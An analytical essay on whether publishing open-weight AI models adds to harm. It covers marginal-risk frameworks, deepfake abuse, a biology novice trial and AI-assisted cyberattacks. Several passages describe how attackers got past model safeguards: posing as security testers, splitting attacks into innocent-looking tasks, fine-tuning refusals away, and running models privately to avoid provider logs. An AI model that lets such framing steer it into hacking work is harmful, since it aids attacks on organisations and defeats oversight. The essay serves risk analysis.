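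Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which is four doublings. If American companies gave up half of theirs, they would still be three doublings ahead. Computing power is only a rough guide to a company's lead, which also depends on how well the company uses its chips.

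Theft could undo some of this. Lifland and colleagues, who want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, warn that China could probably steal the methods for building an AI that automates research, and perhaps the AI's weights. In *AI 2027*, China goes from six months behind to about two months behind after stealing an American model. If the leading developers paused without improving their security, thieves would have more time to steal a model, and the stolen model would take longer to become outdated.

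A slowdown could also leave the public exposed to open models for longer, as the LessWrong critic of *AI 2027* pointed out. Suppose closed models already have a dangerous ability, open-weight models will gain it in 6 months, and strong AI defences will take 18 months. The public would then be exposed for 12 months. If the leaders pause for a year and the defences arrive a year later, the exposure doubles to 24 months unless open developers pause too or people use the time to build other defences. A pause is more likely to delay the danger as well if it begins before any closed model has the ability, because open developers would then have to discover it themselves.

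## Whether open weights add to the harm

An open-weight model may be dangerous for months or years, but the harm it causes depends on what people would have done without it. A thief who would otherwise have used a closed model, or ordinary hacking software, may do no more damage with an open-weight one. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. This risk can be large for one kind of misuse and close to zero for another.

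### Defining marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If a release creates a 1% chance of an attack that costs $10 billion, and changes nothing else, its marginal risk is $100 million. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

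The framework comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought many studies of misuse proved too little because they showed only that an open model can do something harmful. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but that information is also on the internet.

How much harm open weights add depends on whether the open release is compared with no release or with a closed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of fraud costs society $100 million a year. It would cost $110 million if a developer offered a new model through its own service, and $130 million if the developer published the weights. Open release then adds $30 million compared with no release, but $20 million compared with a closed release. If the closed service had such poor safeguards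 that fraud would cost $125 million, publishing the weights would add only $5 million. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safe, since people get around their safeguards too.

Their framework has six steps. A researcher names the threat and who might carry it out, estimates the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The researcher then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list, and six left something out. They concluded that those six couldn't establish by themselves that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

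Other researchers have tried to quantify the comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the harm in a world where nobody uses language models, based on past incidents, crime statistics and expert judgment, then repeats the estimate with language models included. This should work fairly well for common crimes such as fraud. It works less well for the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because that danger doesn't exist without AI and so there is no baseline to compare with. Tse and colleagues left that danger out of their framework for open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

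### The moving baseline

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that small increases in risk can look acceptable one at a time but compound into a large one. This can happen when each release is judged against what already exists, because every published model becomes part of that baseline and the next one is compared with a riskier world.

Suppose that ten releases each add 5% to the risk that existed just before them. The total risk is then

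1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times what it was at the start, an increase of 63%. Nobody who examined a single release would have found more than 5%. After fifteen such releases, the risk would have doubled.

A government could avoid this by measuring from a fixed date. If it allowed the total to rise by no more than 20%, the first three releases would raise it by about 16% and the fourth would break the limit. The fourth developer might reasonably complain that its model was no worse than the others. A fixed baseline also goes out of date when defences improve, because a model that was dangerous on the chosen date may have become fairly harmless.

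Zhang adds that comparisons of marginal risk mean little unless developers share a baseline, which is hard to establish. Two companies could release equally dangerous models in the same week and report very different marginal risks because one used the best closed model as its baseline and the other used a web search.

The harm that would occur without a release also depends on what rivals would do, and some of them might hold back if the first developer did. A developer that assumes its rivals will release their models regardless will underestimate the risk its own release adds, and may help cause those rival releases.

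### Sexual images

Open image models are the clearest case of added harm. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added considerably to the risk from fake sexual images, even though people were making such images long before these models existed. Some used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women by 2020.

Anyone can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person. Once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, other people can make images of that person without Photoshop skills. Closed services can block requests for such images, but users can easily remove the blocks from a downloaded model. Many open image models run on a laptop or even a phone, so users don't need to rent servers from a hosting company.

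Investigators of child sexual abuse have found much the same. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such material, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Offenders favoured open models because they could download everything they needed and work offline, where no company would notice. In 2026 Casper and colleagues still described altered open-weight models as the most common tools for this crime.

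Closed models have caused similar harm when their developers allowed it. In January 2026, users of xAI's closed model Grok made large numbers of sexualized images of real women and some of children. xAI restricted the feature after several governments objected. The developer of an open model couldn't have restricted it after release, although it could have filtered sexual images out of the training data beforehand.

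Nobody can say how large the added harm is. Bengio and colleagues consider the abuse well documented but find little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, and recommended targeting models tailored to produce sexual images and the websites where those images circulate.

We can't infer much from this case about whether Moonshot should publish its next Kimi model. The image models that offenders use are small and far from the frontier, and a lag of a few months would have made little difference to victims.

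### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological weapons could do far more damage, but there are no known attacks to count. Even a serious danger could easily go unnoticed for a while. If a release created a 1% chance each year of a man-made epidemic, there would be a 99% chance of no such epidemic in the first year. Researchers therefore have to test whether AI helps people make these weapons.

The most direct test is a randomized trial published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

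This is good news, but the percentages represent only four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the models could have nearly doubled the novices' success rate without the trial detecting it. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), though these differences may be due to chance.

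The result fits an earlier suspicion that information isn't the main obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people little advantage over the internet in learning how to carry out a biological attack. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice, which few people can get from reading instructions.

However, the participants used models from mid-2025, mostly closed ones, and anyone can now download a better model. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scores well above the closed models of that summer on Epoch AI's index. A more capable model might help a novice recover from the mistakes that stopped most of the participants, although the index doesn't measure how well a model coaches someone through laboratory work. There seems to be no published trial of this kind with models from 2026.

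The trial also compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones. Suppose a 2026 model can help a novice. If it is closed, the developer can block dangerous biology questions and report customers who keep asking them. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices. Someone who downloads an equally capable open model can remove its safeguards, so most of the added risk could come from the open release.

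### Attacks with closed and open models

There is much more evidence about hacking, but it is mixed. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had programs for this, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. Defenders could also use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software. But Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their advantage in tools, and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 could build working browser exploits by the autumn of 2026, so their conclusion may no longer hold.

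The best-documented AI attack used a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

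The hackers got around Claude's training by posing as employees of security firms who were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small jobs that looked legitimate by themselves. Claude mapped networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimated that it did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and spent a few minutes approving each major step. Claude sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

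Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning the victims. It could do this because every request passed through its own service. Closed release limited the damage, but it did not prevent the first break-ins.

In August 2026, news organizations reported an attack on Taiwan's government, which Axios described as the work of "open-source AI agents". It isn't known whether the hackers used an open-weight model. According to Tom's Hardware, they built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs that let a language model carry out long tasks. Such programs can work with closed models as well as open ones. Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, couldn't determine which model the hackers used.

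The hackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorized security test, much as the group that used Claude had done. They wouldn't have needed this trick if they had fine-tuned the refusals away. This is a small clue that they used either a closed model or an open-weight one they hadn't altered.

The attack lasted from July 1 to July 4 and used up to eight agents at once. Starting from one government website, the agents mapped 21 systems, broke into 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The hackers then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry called the attack a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. The ministry also said the agencies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says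 it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) concludes that the hackers used familiar techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and exploiting badly configured login systems, but worked faster. In a separate case that Tenable describes, an AI agent worked out why one of its commands had failed and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds. Tenable sells security products, so it has an interest in making such threats sound urgent, but it also warns that only Dream has analysed the files from the Taiwan attack.

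Hackers have certainly used open-weight models in other attacks. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, obtained scripts and logs from hackers linked to the Chinese government who used DeepSeek's models. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's websites. According to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, such groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started giving routine work to AI. Some of them also use Claude Code and ChatGPT, so the increase doesn't measure how much open weights added.

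People working alone have used these models too. Tenable describes a Chinese-speaking hacker, probably based in Zhuhai, who connected Hermes to a DeepSeek model and had it look for vulnerable systems, but the confirmed break-ins came from the hacker's own manual work. In the campaign that GreyNoise tracked, one person with an open-weight model broke into 395 organizations. That harm counts towards marginal risk only if the attacker couldn't, or wouldn't, have done the same with a closed model.

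### Whether being watched deters attackers

Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, gives a reason to think that many attackers wouldn't have used a closed model. Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, was responding to the release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Until then, he argues, an attacker who wanted a first-rate AI agent had to keep opening fake accounts with a closed provider and find prompts that tricked the model into helping. Even if this worked, the provider kept logs, and if it later discovered the attack, defenders could use them to learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe believes this risk had discouraged attackers from making full use of AI agents since late 2025.

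In Saxe's view, GLM-5.2 removed the danger because an attacker could train it to accept any request and run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Together, the chips have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model's 750 billion weights at one byte each. At Tom's Hardware's figure of $30 an hour for eight rented accelerators, running the model for a month would cost about $22,000. Saxe expected a black market to develop, selling private access to criminals who couldn't run the model themselves.

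On this argument, an open-weight model can add risk even if it is no better at hacking than the closed models already on sale. Suppose an attacker expects to make $100,000 from a month's work, and exposure would cost the equivalent of $400,000 in lost tools, seized money or time in prison. If the closed provider's logs have a 30% chance of exposing the attack, the expected loss is $120,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If the attacker instead runs an open model privately for $22,000, they can expect to make $78,000. But if the closed provider has only a 5% chance of exposing the attack, the expected loss is $20,000. The attack is then worthwhile with either model, so the open one adds almost no risk.

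Saxe offers no data on how many attackers were deterred. The operation against 30 organizations supports part of his argument, since Anthropic's records exposed the hackers' methods and targets. But the hackers had used Claude anyway, sending it thousands of requests at their busiest. The Straits Times also describes a company selling hacking software that used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. People who work for a government, or under its protection, probably have less to fear from exposure than ordinary criminals do, so Saxe's argument is more convincing for criminals.

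TeamT5's findings partly support Saxe as well. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, says Chinese hackers would very much like to use Western models but find their safeguards harder to get around. The researchers also mention DeepSeek's low cost. These are good reasons to prefer an open-weight model, but they don't show that hackers worry about logs, which is the reason Saxe gives.

Attackers may not have switched to open-weight models earlier because the large ones are difficult and expensive to run. A reader who commented on Saxe's article was surprised that criminals hadn't taken to DeepSeek's V4 models as they had to Claude Code, and suggested that large models are still hard to run and that hosting companies might also be watching their customers. As of August, TeamT5 had not seen an attack using Kimi K3, apparently because the model cost too much to run. Tse and colleagues similarly expect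 misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from attackers with plenty of resources. Cost may therefore limit some misuse of open models, as observation does for closed ones, though this protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

Attackers may also have to choose between privacy and a more capable model. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The tests weren't identical, but the difference is large. Some attackers might risk being logged to use the better model on a difficult target, but GLM-5.3 is probably good enough to attack a badly defended school or small business.

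Saxe wants closed developers to give defenders much wider access to their best models, even if a few attackers also gain access, and in June he criticized the restrictions on Mythos. This is consistent with his argument, because if attackers fear observation, a company that watches its customers closely can take the risk of admitting more of them. He doesn't conclude that governments should ban open weights.

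### Misuse that nobody records

Counting known attacks is a poor way to compare open and closed models. A closed provider can search its own logs, but it decides what to publish, and it may be more willing to announce an attack it caught than one it missed. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, not other models, and outsiders cannot check most of its account of the September 2025 operation.

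The developer of an open-weight model has even less to report, because it can't see how people use their copies. Researchers have mostly learned about private use when attackers were careless, so more careful attackers may never appear in the record. The hacker in Zhuhai left a workspace exposed on the internet, and Dream found the Taiwan attackers' files in an online archive.

Similar numbers of known attacks could reflect very different true numbers. Suppose that outsiders learn of one in five attacks with closed models but only one in fifty with open-weight models. Ten known cases of each would mean 50 attacks with closed models and 500 with open ones. If attackers who run their own models tend to be careless, more of their attacks would be discovered, and the true numbers might be much closer. Nobody knows these proportions, so the same list of incidents is compatible with a small or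 a large marginal risk.

Victims can supply some of the missing evidence, because they know about attacks that no AI company has seen. But they usually find only the attacker's commands and malicious files, which may look the same whichever model wrote them. TeamT5 said even its researchers couldn't always identify the model.

It is also hard to judge a release's effect by comparing the number of attacks before and after it, because new models come out so often. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 four days later. A rise in attacks that September could have come from either model, or from hackers getting better at using the ones they already had.
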